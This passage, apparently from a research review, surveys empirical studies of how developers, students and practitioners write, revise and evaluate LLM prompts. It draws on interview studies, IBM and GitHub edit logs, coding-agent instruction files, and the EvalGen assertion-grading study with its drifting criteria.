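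Clients and budgets also affect how developers work on prompts. *Development in times of hype* (Dolata, Lange and Schwabe, 2024) studied 52 freelance developers recruited through the job platform Upwork. According to the summary by Liang and colleagues, the freelancers found it hard to identify the source of incorrect responses, as developers in other studies did, and complained of tight budgets and clients with unrealistic expectations. A follow-up, *More Attention, Transformation, Acceleration, and Exploration* (Dolata, Lange and Schwabe, 2025), treats inflated expectations as a general burden on freelancers during technology hypes. A freelancer may therefore deliver a prompt knowing that it needs another week of testing, because the client won't pay for the week. An engineer at a large company is less likely to describe a prompt as finished because the client's money has run out.

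### Teams at work on the same task

In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications* (later retitled *Prototyping with Prompts*), Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024) watched people write prompts instead of asking them about it afterwards. In the summer of 2023 they ran 13 workshops, each with a product manager, a designer and a software engineer. Each team had a little over an hour to work on a tool that would write Instagram adverts. None of the 39 participants had built an application on generative AI before.

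Most teams started with an existing advert and wrote instructions that would produce something similar. This gave them something to compare outputs with when there was no correct answer, but it also made the prompt too specific to the example. In the first five workshops the brief described a single beauty product, and the teams mostly designed a tool for that product. The researchers then added posts from a beauty brand and a clothing brand, and later teams did better at designing a general tool. A few people checked on their own initiative whether their prompts would work for other cases. One team replaced American football with tennis in its prompt for a promotion to see whether the advert would change to match.

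The workshops complicate Liang's conclusion that writing prompts brings programming and machine-learning skills together in one person. In the workshops, product managers led the discussion of who would use the tool, designers considered what those users should be able to change, and engineers proposed parameters such as audience and tone. At first, designers and engineers each tended to see the prompt as the other's job. The researchers had asked everyone to contribute the expertise of their role, which must have encouraged this division. Still, tone is a product decision even when an engineer writes it into the prompt, and users may never learn that someone chose the tone.

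Two episodes from the workshops are useful for judging interviews. In the first, a product manager asked for at least 100 characters, got 174 and complained that the model had ignored the requirement, although, as recorded, the reply met it. The manager had perhaps meant "about 100" or "at most 100", but blamed the unpredictability of language models. In the second, another manager, unhappy with some adverts, asked for a serious tone, lowered the temperature and requested three versions at once. The result was much better, but the improvement may have come from the new tone, the lower temperature or just the number of attempts.

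### What a remembered edit can show

If an interviewer had spoken to these two managers a month later, the first might have said sincerely that models ignore length limits, and the second that asking for a serious tone fixes bad adverts. When a developer describes an edit in an interview, her account is weak evidence both of why she made it and of what it did.

Interviewers can reduce errors in developers' accounts of why they wrote or changed a prompt. Parnin and colleagues kept asking for recent examples from the engineers' own work, and most of the developers in Liang's study had their prompts open. Having the text available limits what someone can misremember, but it rarely shows why a line is there. A developer may have added a ban on surnames after a summary included one, copied it from a colleague's prompt, or added it as a precaution. Parnin and colleagues also warn that interviewees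 sometimes describe what they think they ought to do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which observed development work as it happened, makes the related criticism that the accounts earlier research collected afterwards give little view of how developers make decisions in context.

Showing that an edit helped requires different evidence, which is outputs from the old and new prompts on the same inputs. Developers often lack this because they tend to edit just after a bad reply and may credit the edit if the next reply happens to be good, as the people with the cooking bot did. A developer who makes this mistake keeps the edit and later tells an interviewer why it was needed. Better memory wouldn't correct the mistake, because she accurately remembers what she saw.

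Interviews are much better evidence about constraints and beliefs. An engineer who had to stop running tests because they cost too much is unlikely to be wrong about that, and developers do disagree about examples, regardless of who is right.

### The questions developers ask about their own prompts

*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers ask when they change a prompt. The researchers started from unused parts of 16 of the 2024 interviews, so this part is not independent of the earlier study. In 2025 they watched eight graduate students work on prompts for their own projects, for 47 minutes on average, and then surveyed developers. The survey results cover 50 people, including the eight students. The researchers compared the final list of 50 questions with the features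 of 72 research and commercial tools.

The observed sessions were less tidy than interview accounts. One student, who was building a coding agent, spent over 55 minutes trying to understand the code that assembled the prompt. Another ran a game-playing agent on several models, forgot which one an earlier run had used, and had to check the project's stored versions. A third switched back and forth between the old and new outputs to see what an edit had changed. The researchers mention two of the eight trying a change on fresh inputs to check that it worked consistently.

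They found no tool that addressed 16 of the 50 questions. Four of the 16 were among those that developers rated most frequent or most helpful to have answered:

- Which other parts of the prompt are related to the part I want to change?
- Where in the code does this part of the prompt depend on something?
- How representative are my test examples?
- Which part of my edit caused this behaviour?

About 90 per cent of respondents who rated the question about test examples said it came up often, and about as many wanted help with it. People rated a question only if they had already called the broader task frequent or worth supporting, so the percentages are useful for ranking problems within a task but don't show what share of all developers have each problem. For example, 45 per cent of respondents said they often had to understand a prompt's dependencies on code, but among those who went on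 to rate the specific question of where the dependencies were, about 90 per cent said it came up often.

Some of the four gaps are also easier for tools to fill than others. A coding agent can search a project for the code that fills a template's slot, so the second question is probably easier to answer now than the count of tools suggests. No tool can determine from the examples alone whether they are representative, because that depends on what users will type. Developers may not find out even after release. One of Parnin's engineers could see which of a copilot's functions people used but couldn't see what they had asked, for privacy reasons.

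Answering the last question requires an experiment. If an edit adds a rule, removes an example and reorders the instructions, the developer has eight combinations of old and new parts to compare. Running each combination five times on 50 inputs takes 2,000 calls, or $20 to $40 at the prices Parnin's engineer quoted. That is affordable for an important change, but somebody still has to judge the 2,000 outputs or trust an automatic check to do it.

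Tools also didn't record why a developer had made a change. Seven participants in the information-needs study wanted to look up these reasons, but only two could recover any, one from memory and the other from a spreadsheet. If developers can't recover their reasons while still working on a project, the reasons they give interviewers may be unreliable.

### Agents, stronger models and automatic optimisers

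Missing reasons cause more trouble when models improve. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. All of them built agents for software engineering, such as systems that write or review code. Several interviewees said that rules and fallback procedures written for a weaker model could hold back a stronger one, and one called these old mechanisms "shackles".

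The summariser's prompt might include an instruction to list every speaker before writing the summary, added because an early model confused the customer with the agent. A newer model doesn't confuse them, so the instruction now only makes the summaries longer. A developer who knows why the line is there can test whether it is still needed, but one who doesn't will probably leave it in, since removing a line from a working prompt looks riskier than keeping it.

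Developers cannot always choose when to face this problem. Lyu's interviewees reported that a supplier's update to a model could improve or damage their system even when their own code and prompts stayed the same. Parnin's engineers already knew that a new model could disrupt a prompt, but in an agent an update can affect more of the system, because the model also plans the steps and chooses the tools. About 68 per cent of the survey respondents thought it effective to separate the lasting parts of a system from those that only compensate for a current model's weaknesses. This is sensible advice, but to follow it developers need to have recorded their reasons, which they rarely do.

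Some of what Lyu and colleagues describe as new was already happening in 2023. Their interviewees store prompts and other written instructions alongside the code and review them as they would code, but the engineers in Parnin's study already kept prompts in version control that year. These texts now make up more of the product, and they include "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular tasks, and rules about what information an agent receives. Developers still revise in response to outputs, but they can now change skills and rules as well as prompts. One interviewee explained that if an agent gets only 70 or 80 per cent of the way, "you go change the prompt or add some skills".

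A clearer difference is that many of these teams now define a test before they start revising and use its results to guide the work. This may be easier for them than for other developers, because a program can run the code an agent writes and check whether it works. Even so, 18 of the 20 said they had no signal they could trust to tell them whether an agent's output was good. One ran the same model with the same surrounding software twice and got different scores, so could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from a design flaw. The same problem led Parnin's engineer to run every test ten times.

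Programs can now do much of the rewording. An automatic prompt optimiser generates new versions of a prompt, scores each on a set of examples and keeps the best. Of the 72 tools in the information-needs study, 28 suggest or make improvements to a prompt, some with a single click, and two of the study's participants had an AI assistant draft changes for them. An optimiser can try far more wordings than a person would, and its choice isn't affected by attachment to any of them. But the result depends entirely on the examples and the score. If the score for the summariser rewards short summaries without surnames, the optimiser may well choose a prompt that produces summaries missing half the promises made to customers. The developer spends less time on wording but has to specify much more exactly what a good summary is.

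Liang, Yang and colleagues suggest giving such programs the history that human developers struggle to keep, including earlier versions, their outputs and the reasons for each decision. This could stop an optimiser from deleting a line that prevents a rare but serious error that a small set of examples might never trigger. The history could also mislead the optimiser if the reasons are wrong. For example, the product manager with the 174 characters would have written "added this because the model ignores length limits" in good faith, but that note is only as reliable as the test behind it.

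## Records of prompt edits in code repositories, company tools and classrooms

A researcher reading a log of that product manager's session would have seen that the reply met the length requirement. Such records preserve the exact wording of each saved version, in order. But many leave out the outputs and the reasons for the edits, so researchers have to guess from a change in the text what the person was trying to fix.

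How detailed these records are depends on when the system saves a version. A prompt-writing tool can save one every time someone presses "submit", while a code repository holds only the versions that a developer chose to commit (store permanently with a short message about the change).

### Every submission in a company tool

In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) used logs from an internal IBM tool where employees try out prompts on various models. The logs covered 1,712 people over three weeks in 2023. The researchers split the logs into sessions at pauses of at least 20 minutes, then read 57 sessions closely and labelled 1,523 edits. They chose sessions with at least 20 prompts, most of them edited, so the average session length of 43 minutes reflects persistent users rather than typical ones.

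The median time between prompt submissions was 32 seconds, including the wait for the model's reply. Most new versions closely resembled the one before.

People edited the context more often than the instructions. The context is the material the model works from, such as a document, a user's question or sample answers. Some of these edits came from the way the tool worked: it added each reply to the end of the prompt, so a simulated conversation produced a series of context edits. But people also refined their instructions on one document and then swapped in others to see whether the instructions still worked. The people improving the cooking bot hardly ever did this. The logs don't record how carefully anyone read the results.

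About 22 per cent of the edits changed several things at once, and nearly half of these changed both the context and an instruction. A fifth of all edits also came with a change of settings, most often a switch to another model. Someone who makes several changes at once can't tell from a better reply which one helped, as with the workshop manager who changed the tone and the temperature together.

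People undid or redid an earlier change in 11 per cent of edits. The share was 8 or 9 per cent for the task description, 25 per cent for instructions about length, and 40 per cent for instructions about what to do when the model lacks an answer. The two higher figures are imprecise because people seldom edited those kinds of instruction. Desmond and Brachman suggest that people had forgotten what they had already tried, or that some edits had little effect or an unwanted one. Undoing an edit can also be good practice, since restoring the old wording can show whether the new wording made the difference.

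### What developers commit

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of prompt edits in public code. The researchers started with PromptSet, a collection of about 61,000 prompts from Python projects on GitHub. After removing prompts shorter than 15 words, they kept projects with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and six months of activity, which left 1,568. They traced the files containing prompts through every committed version up to August 2024 and found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects.

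The two studies sorted edits into similar categories. This comparison merges a few of the repository study's smaller categories to match the company study's, and an edit can count in more than one category.

| Kind of edit | Company tool (Desmond and Brachman) | Public repositories (Tafreshipour and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or corrected, same meaning | 34% | 22% |
| Added | 27% | 30% |
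| Changed in meaning | 18% | 25% |
| Removed | 15% | 9% |
| Moved or reformatted | 5% | 10% |
| Other | 1% | 3% |

Rewording makes up a smaller share of the committed changes. This may be because people try many wordings between commits and save only the last, but the studies also differed in their users, tasks and definitions. Agreement between the two labellers was only about 70 per cent in the company study and 65 per cent in the other, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Repositories also don't record most document swaps, because a template contains only a slot for the document.

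Committed prompts mostly grow, with additions outnumbering removals by more than three to one. Of the changes to a particular part of a prompt, 60 per cent concerned detailed instructions and constraints, and only two changes out of 942 concerned the basic task. In the running example, the task would still be to write a summary, but the list of rules would get longer.

Developers rarely recorded why they changed a prompt. Of 931 commits that changed one, 204 (21.9 per cent) mentioned the prompt in the commit message, and 142 of those had only something like "Tweak prompts". The other 62, about 7 per cent of all the commits, included specific information, but some of those described the change without giving a reason. Tafreshipour and colleagues also report that about 60 per cent of the commits belonged to work on new features. This figure is less reliable because a language model classified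 the commits, using a method they report as 51 per cent accurate.

### Contradictory rules and missing tests

As a prompt grows, its instructions can start to contradict each other. Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model compare prompts before and after each edit and flag conflicts that the edit had introduced. Two of the researchers read the 205 changes it flagged and confirmed 15. Eight of the 15 contained contradictory instructions, such as a request for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" in a prompt that later said "Keep it short!" Four had structural faults such as misplaced tags. In the other three, an instruction no longer matched the format around it. One developer had changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left the tag that told the software to buy.

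Fifteen conflicts in 1,262 changes is about 1 per cent, a low rate for faults that a careful reader could find without running anything. The true number could be higher, since nobody read the changes that the model had passed. The check also could not detect a rule that was consistent with the rest of the prompt but made the outputs worse.

The researchers tried to run old and new prompts from 101 projects whose developers had documented a change, and succeeded with seven. Many projects had no tests for the part that used a language model, and many prompts had slots that only a user, a database or another live service could fill. In four of the seven, the output changed as the developer had intended, in two it stayed the same, and in one it changed in an unintended way. Seven cases are too few to show how often edits work. The 94 failures are more informative, since they mean that an outsider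 usually can't check whether a prompt edit in a public project helped. The developers may have had private test data or tried the prompt by hand.

### Instructions inside coding agents

More recent studies examine coding agents, which read, change and run a project's code. *Agent READMEs*, a 2025 study of the instruction files that developers write for such agents, also reports that the files grow by small additions, with very few deletions. Because commits to these files came days apart, the paper concludes that developers were adding rules as new requirements came up rather than tuning the files by trial and error.

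The second half of that conclusion is plausible, but the gaps between commits are poor evidence for the first half, because a developer can edit such a file, watch the agent, and edit it again many times before committing. In the company logs, people resubmitted about every half minute, and none of those resubmissions would appear in a repository.

Another weakness of repositories is that software often assembles a prompt from pieces scattered through the code. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They installed 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, gave each the same one-line request and intercepted the first message it sent to its main model. The message contained the supplier's instructions and descriptions of the tools the model could use. In the latest releases, it was about 29,000 to 125,000 characters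 long, and the user's request made up less than 0.1 per cent of it.

Only 29 per cent of new releases changed this material, and a few large revisions made up half the editing in each agent. The suppliers deleted far more than the developers in the earlier studies did. Across the five agents, they added about 306,000 characters of instructions and removed about 264,000. Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown most of that rewriting.

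One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for looking them up, and the next release restored them a day later. The removal looks like a mistake, but the code is private and the captured messages contain no explanation.

For the four agents with public code, Paixão and colleagues searched commit messages, review discussions and linked reports for reasons. Of 496 groups of changes, 48 per cent had a stated reason for the change to the instructions themselves. Another 42 per cent had an explanation only for the accompanying software change, such as a new feature, and 10 per cent had no explanation. The 48 per cent is much higher than the 7 per cent of commits with specific messages in 2024, but it doesn't show that developers in general now keep better notes, because the researchers looked in more places and these are large projects where colleagues review most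 changes. Reviewed changes had no explanation 7 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the rest.

### Students who had the answers

None of these records can show whether a developer fails to improve a prompt because she can't tell which outputs are good, or because she can tell but doesn't know what to change. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, designed an experiment that largely removed the difficulty of judging outputs.

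The researchers recruited 120 students at three American institutions who had passed one introductory programming course and taken no others. Each student worked on eight problems from a pool of 48, all at the level of that course. For each problem, the student saw the name of a function (a small piece of a program) and several sample inputs with the correct outputs, then described the function in English. OpenAI's Codex model wrote code from the description. The software ran the code on the samples and showed which ones failed, and the student could revise the description or move on. The researchers had already confirmed that each problem could be solved with a suitable description.

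The researchers automated the checking because a student who wrongly accepts bad code moves on to the next problem without showing how they would have revised the prompt.

Even with this help, students solved only 57 per cent of their problems, and only 24 per cent of their attempts succeeded. One student needed 32 attempts at a single problem, and another gave up after 26. When the researchers ran the prompts repeatedly through a second model of similar ability, the average prompt produced correct code 22 per cent of the time, so bad luck with the model's random outputs doesn't explain these results. Students also didn't visibly improve with practice, since those who met a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than those who met it at the start.

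The model's replies were sometimes little help in deciding what to change. For 72 of the 120 students, at least one edit to a description returned exactly the same faulty code. This had happened in 70 of the 340 cases where a student gave up. When students resubmitted a description unchanged, they usually got different code. Many students thought the model looked up keywords. That theory explains neither result, but it encourages people to search for the right technical term.

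### Missing facts and wrong words

Lucchetti and colleagues tested whether technical terms were the problem. They used descriptions that 80 students had written in the same experiment, so their study helps explain why beginners struggle but isn't independent evidence that they do.

The researchers first replaced each term a student had used for one of 12 programming concepts with other terms that students use. They ran the original and edited prompts many times through two newer models and compared how often the code passed. Replacing loose terms with standard ones did not reliably raise the pass rate, but some loose terms lowered it, such as "set" for a list or "print" for returning a value. These substitutions changed the meaning as well as the style, because in programming a set is different from a list and printing a value is different from returning it.

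Then they mapped how 303 attempts at a problem changed with each edit. For each problem, experienced teachers listed the facts ("clues") that a description should contain and marked which ones each edit added, removed or reworded. In one problem, the function adds up a grocery bill with tax. A student explained correctly how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax, but the code failed. The described calculation gives 15.4401 for the first sample, but the expected answer was 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next version passed.

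When the final description contained every clue, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when at least one was missing. Many students got into loops, making edits that led back to a failure they had already seen. Students eventually solved the problem in 30 per cent of attempts with a loop, compared with 72 per cent of attempts without one. Three quarters of the edits inside these loops only reworded or adjusted facts already in the description, although a fact was usually missing. Students got out of the loop in 44 attempts, 33 of them after adding a new clue or more detail to an old one.

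The comparison of 86 with 40 per cent probably overstates the effect of the clues. The teachers drew up their lists partly by looking at descriptions that had worked, so some of the link between clues and success was built in, and students who noticed every clue may have been better at the task in other ways. The word-swapping experiment avoids these problems because the researchers changed only the words and left the rest of each description alone. Together, the two parts are good evidence that these students needed to say more, and that using better terms for what they had already said would have helped much less.

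*From Prompts to Propositions*, another study of students' prompts, also describes students rewording and resubmitting prompts, and it too interprets this as a possible sign of trial and error. One frustrated student wrote "it is stupid" as their sixth prompt.

### Revising is hard even when judging is easy

The students knew after every attempt whether the code had passed, but they still failed at more than two fifths of the problems. So the lack of an answer key can't be the only reason prompts are hard to improve. Students can tell from a failed test that something is wrong, but not which sentence is missing from the prompt. Van der Maden and colleagues call the same problem among professionals the "results-actionability gap", meaning that people have evaluation results but don't know what to change.

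The experiment doesn't show how much each difficulty contributes, because every student had the tests. Measuring that would require giving the tests to a random half of the participants and having the other half judge the code themselves. Judging is hard for beginners too. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied it separately with 32 students, who struggled to understand generated code well enough to say whether it was correct.

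Unlike most developers, the students also had to work out the rule from examples before they could describe it, and about 10 per cent mentioned trouble understanding a problem. They may have left out some clues because they hadn't noticed them, rather than because they didn't realise the model needed them.

Professionals also leave things out, even when they know what they want. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, analysed a month of logs from a tool at Google that rewrites selected code on request. In about 7 per cent of roughly 100,000 requests, the developer repeated the previous prompt, in one case 13 times. Those who changed the wording usually changed little. After rejecting a result, developers were more likely to start typing the code themselves than to ask again. The researchers suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt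 against that of writing the code by hand, so a short, vague prompt may be a reasonable risk. Someone writing a template for thousands of calls has much more reason to make the effort.

Nam and colleagues then paired 72 requests that had disappointed the developer with the code the developer eventually wanted, which they usually took from the project half an hour later. They gave each pair to a language model and had it rewrite the request. The rewritten requests produced the wanted result in 43 of the 72 cases (60 per cent). Developers had most often left out specifics, such as a name or a value, and the method they had in mind. Because the model was given the wanted code, it could copy parts of that code into the request, so 60 per cent is a generous estimate of how many failures a fuller prompt would have prevented. A similar program that inferred the missing details from the surrounding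 code improved about 27 per cent of the results in a separate set of 33.

The models in the classroom and company studies are old, and much of this work is no longer needed. A current coding agent that has the sample inputs and outputs can run the tests and correct its own code, so the grocery-bill student would no longer need to write the sentence about rounding. Better models also guess unstated details correctly more often, but they can still guess wrong when several readings are reasonable. In the grocery problem, a close look at the expected output would have revealed the missing fact, but a call summary has no sample answers to settle the matter. If the summariser's prompt doesn't say whether "we'll look into it" counts as a promise, the developer may not have decided that herself.

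## Watching practitioners grade outputs: criteria that change during grading

A developer grading a summary that lists "we'll look into it" as a promise would have to decide whether the phrase counts as one. Shankar and colleagues watched practitioners make decisions like this while using EvalGen, and some then wanted to change standards they had approved minutes earlier. The tool's design matters for interpreting what they did because it affected which outputs they saw and what their grades could express.

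### How EvalGen chooses an assertion

EvalGen starts from the prompt that the user wants to test and a set of outputs from it.

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, such as a word limit. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria and chooses whether code or a language model will check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion, since any one of them may misread the criterion or contain a programming error. The tool runs each candidate on all the outputs straight away and drops those that crash.
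3. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs one at a time as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many outputs that the user called good. The limit in the user study was 20 per cent.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen assertions agree with the grades. The user can then run them on every output, graded or not.

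Users who preferred to start with outputs could grade at least five before seeing any suggested criteria.

The tool chose outputs for grading by alternating between those with high and low scores. An output's score was the sum of the pass rates of the assertions it failed. Failing an assertion that 95 per cent of outputs passed added 0.95, while failing one that only 10 per cent passed added 0.1, because failing an assertion that nearly every output fails is weak evidence about any one output. When Shankar and colleagues tried random selection instead, with 16 grades per trial, the quality of the resulting assertions varied a lot from trial to trial. Alternating gave steadier results, but it probably showed users odd outputs sooner than ordinary use would have, which gave them more reasons to rethink their criteria.

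Giving one grade to a whole output also loses information. EvalGen treats "good" as a pass on every criterion, so if a user grades a summary "good" despite an unwanted surname, that grade counts against any assertion that catches surnames.

### Scoring a set of assertions

The report card gives two rates for the chosen set. Coverage is the share of outputs graded bad that at least one assertion fails. The false failure rate is the share of outputs graded good that at least one assertion fails. Shankar and colleagues combine the two into a score called alignment, which is the harmonic mean of coverage (C) and one minus the false failure rate (F):

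alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a set that fails every output has an alignment of zero despite its full coverage. Tossing a coin for each output gives an alignment of about 50 per cent.

Before the user study, the researchers tested EvalGen on two tasks for which two of them had graded every output. One task was to write sales descriptions for 100 Amazon products from product details and customer reviews. The two graders called 49 descriptions bad, often because they repeated complaints from the reviews or ran too long. The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that works without a user. SPADE generates assertions from the history of edits to a prompt. For example, if a developer added a line forbidding surnames, SPADE might generate a check for surnames. It then looks for the smallest adequate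 set of assertions.

| Product descriptions | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions in the set | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs failed (coverage) | 36 of 49 (0.73) | 24 of 49 (0.49) |
| Good outputs failed (false failure rate) | 20 of 51 (0.39) | 20 of 51 (0.39) |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% |

For EvalGen, the formula gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 0.66. For SPADE, it gives 2 × 0.49 × 0.61 / (0.49 + 0.61), or 0.54, which is little better than the coin. SPADE's assertions passed 56 descriptions, of which 25 (45 per cent) were bad, compared with 49 per cent of the whole collection. EvalGen's passed 44, of which 13 (30 per cent) were bad. That is a real improvement, but a shop that relied on EvalGen's assertions would still publish those 13 bad descriptions and throw away 20 good ones.

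Some of those false failures come from combining assertions, because an output must pass every one. If four assertions each wrongly and independently fail 10 per cent of good outputs, together they fail about 34 per cent.

On the other task, extracting facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients, the two tools tied. Both had a coverage of 0.33, a false failure rate of 0.10 and an alignment of 48 per cent, though EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE five. The assertions were more informative than a coin toss, even with an alignment below 50 per cent, because about 60 per cent of the outputs they failed were bad, compared with 32 per cent of all outputs. But they missed most of the bad outputs. Someone deciding whether to use a set of assertions needs both the coverage and the false failure rate, because alignment combines them and doesn't show which kind of error the set makes.

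In the comparison, SPADE had all the grades to work from, while EvalGen had 16 per task. But the researchers wrote the criteria for EvalGen, and they knew what made a description bad because two of them had graded all the outputs. A new user would know less, so EvalGen's advantage on the product task may be smaller in practice.

### Nine practitioners and their second thoughts

Shankar and colleagues recruited their nine participants through a Twitter post seeking people interested in "who validates the validators", so they had probably thought about evaluation more than most developers. Each participant spent up to 40 minutes building assertions for the tweet prompt. The prompt asked for up to three well-known entities, with a sentence about each, and told the model not to extract hashtags as entities.

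Seven participants began with criteria, and all of them used GPT-4's suggestions. The other two graded five to ten outputs first. One of them, P9, started with grading because it seemed to need the least thought, but came to think it was the right way to start because it brought up rules that weren't in the prompt. P2, who started with criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

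Eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted. Five of those eight then changed their minds during grading, in two ways.

*New criteria.* When an output was bad in a way they hadn't thought of, they wanted to add a criterion for it.

Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. P2 and P8 both had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first, they graded an output as bad if any entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

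Participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contains "#Nike", the model might list "#Nike", list "Nike" or leave the company out. P7 noticed that the outputs were inconsistent and began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said. P5 decided that the model shouldn't extract Nike at all, while P9 wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same assertion, a piece of code that looked for the # character. It fitted P9's grades but passed outputs that P5 considered wrong. Grading more outputs would not have helped P5, because EvalGen used grades only to choose among assertions it had already written, and all of those got the criterion wrong in much the same way.

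Changes like these also make the alignment score harder to interpret. Suppose a user grades 16 outputs, marks eight of them bad, and relaxes a criterion halfway through. Three of the early "bad" grades would now be "good", but the user doesn't change them. An assertion that matches the new standard will fail only five of the eight outputs recorded as bad. Its coverage is 63 per cent and its alignment 77 per cent, although it makes no mistakes by the user's current standard.

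By contrast, P8 twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Because EvalGen was choosing assertions to match those grades, P8 was steering it towards a standard that P8 no longer held. Yet P8's grades would look more reliable than those of someone who changed their mind, and professional data labelers are usually told to be consistent.

At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings were 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria, but the ratings only weakly support this explanation. Of the five participants who sounded unsure while grading, three gave a 5, and the other two gave a 1 and a 2. Some dissatisfaction had other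 causes, such as the code that misread the hashtag rule.

Participants were also better placed to notice good outputs that failed than bad outputs that passed. When they ran their assertions on all 100 outputs, eight of them looked down the column for each assertion to check whether the outputs it failed deserved to fail. Only one read across the rows to check whether bad outputs were passing. The other eight could have approved a set of assertions that missed most of the bad outputs, as both tools did on the medical task.

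The study had only nine participants, so it shows that criteria can change during grading but not how often they do. Shankar and colleagues go further, concluding that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, and compare graders to courts, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. They may be right about this, but no participant graded for long enough to test it.

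A later study, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this experience isn't limited to EvalGen or to tweets. Twelve people who had used LLM judges at work had 25 minutes to improve a model's scores for job applications, school essays, emergency patients or shopping results. They also discovered their criteria gradually as they read, and one asked whether the list would ever be complete. Participants who had correct scores to compare with went straight to the largest disagreements, while those with subjective tasks struggled to tell whether they were making progress. The two studies share several researchers, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

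### Teachers and labellers had the same problem

People changed their standards while grading long before language models. Shankar and colleagues cite research on grading software in which instructors often updated their rubrics to cover common errors as they marked more work. Suppose a teacher decides on the thirtieth exam to deduct half a mark for a missing unit instead of a full mark. A careful teacher would then go back and restore half a mark to any of the first 29 students who had lost a full one for that error.

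Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, found that people who label examples to train a classifier also change their criteria as they work. Someone sorting web pages into "about travel" and "not about travel" has to decide where a page on travel insurance belongs, and may decide differently later. The researchers named this concept evolution. They built a tool that let people group and tag items while labelling, so they could keep all the insurance pages together and move them at once if they changed their minds. People labelled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labelling.

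The talk slides *better machine learning through data* include a measurement that the EvalGen study lacks. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7 per cent of the pages the same label both times, so each expert changed about 37 labels. Some of these changes must be careless slips, but slips should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, a statistical test showed that the changes were too lopsided for this, so most of the experts had moved their standard in a particular direction, for example by becoming stricter.

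These were ordinary web pages and nobody was evaluating a model, so standards can shift without any influence from an LLM's outputs. But we can't tell from the slides whether labelling caused the shift, because the experts could have changed their minds for other reasons during the four weeks. The cause is clearer in the EvalGen sessions because participants changed their criteria as they read outputs. But nobody asked them to regrade an output without a reason to reconsider it, so we don't know how much of their inconsistency was due to carelessness.

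### Three explanations for the change

Grading may *reveal* standards that people already hold. Perhaps P5 had always thought that a company named only in a hashtag shouldn't count, but had no reason to say so until seeing one in an output. If this is what usually happens, drift should slow once a grader has seen most kinds of output, and the later criteria are better than the earlier ones.

Another possibility is that grading *creates* standards. P7 doesn't seem to have had a view about "Nike" without its symbol before the session. If so, P7 had no existing preference to uncover and had to make a decision. Others could reasonably decide differently, as P5 and P9 did. A team in this position needs to agree on who decides and write the decision down, because collecting more grades will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.

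The outputs may also bias the standards. P2 and P8 relaxed their proper-noun rule after reading outputs that often broke it. They may have realised that the strict version was unreasonable, or just got used to the error. If a better model had always returned proper nouns, they would have had no reason to relax the rule. A criterion formed this way partly describes what one model usually does, so it would be a poor basis for comparing that model with another and may be too lenient once the developer upgrades.

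All three could happen to different criteria in one session. For each change, it matters whether the grader learned something about the task or adjusted to the model.

### Criteria written before and after reading outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated writing criteria from reading outputs, two steps that EvalGen's users mixed together. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for diet advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then spent about 15 minutes reading three answers from different models, and could revise their criteria or add new ones. Each participant did this for three prompts. Five language models also wrote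 criteria in the same two steps.

After reading the answers, participants wrote about as many new or revised criteria as they had written in ten minutes with only the prompt, but the topics changed. The dietitians had first written criteria about nutrition and none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterward, they wrote an average of 4.2 each about ease of understanding. The teachers went from no criteria about visual layout to an average of 1.8.

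Some added criteria look like standards the experts already held. One answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian added a criterion excluding both. Dietitians tended to name diets to avoid as soon as they read the weight-loss prompt, and this one also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. Reading the answer seems to have reminded her of two more diets she already objected to.

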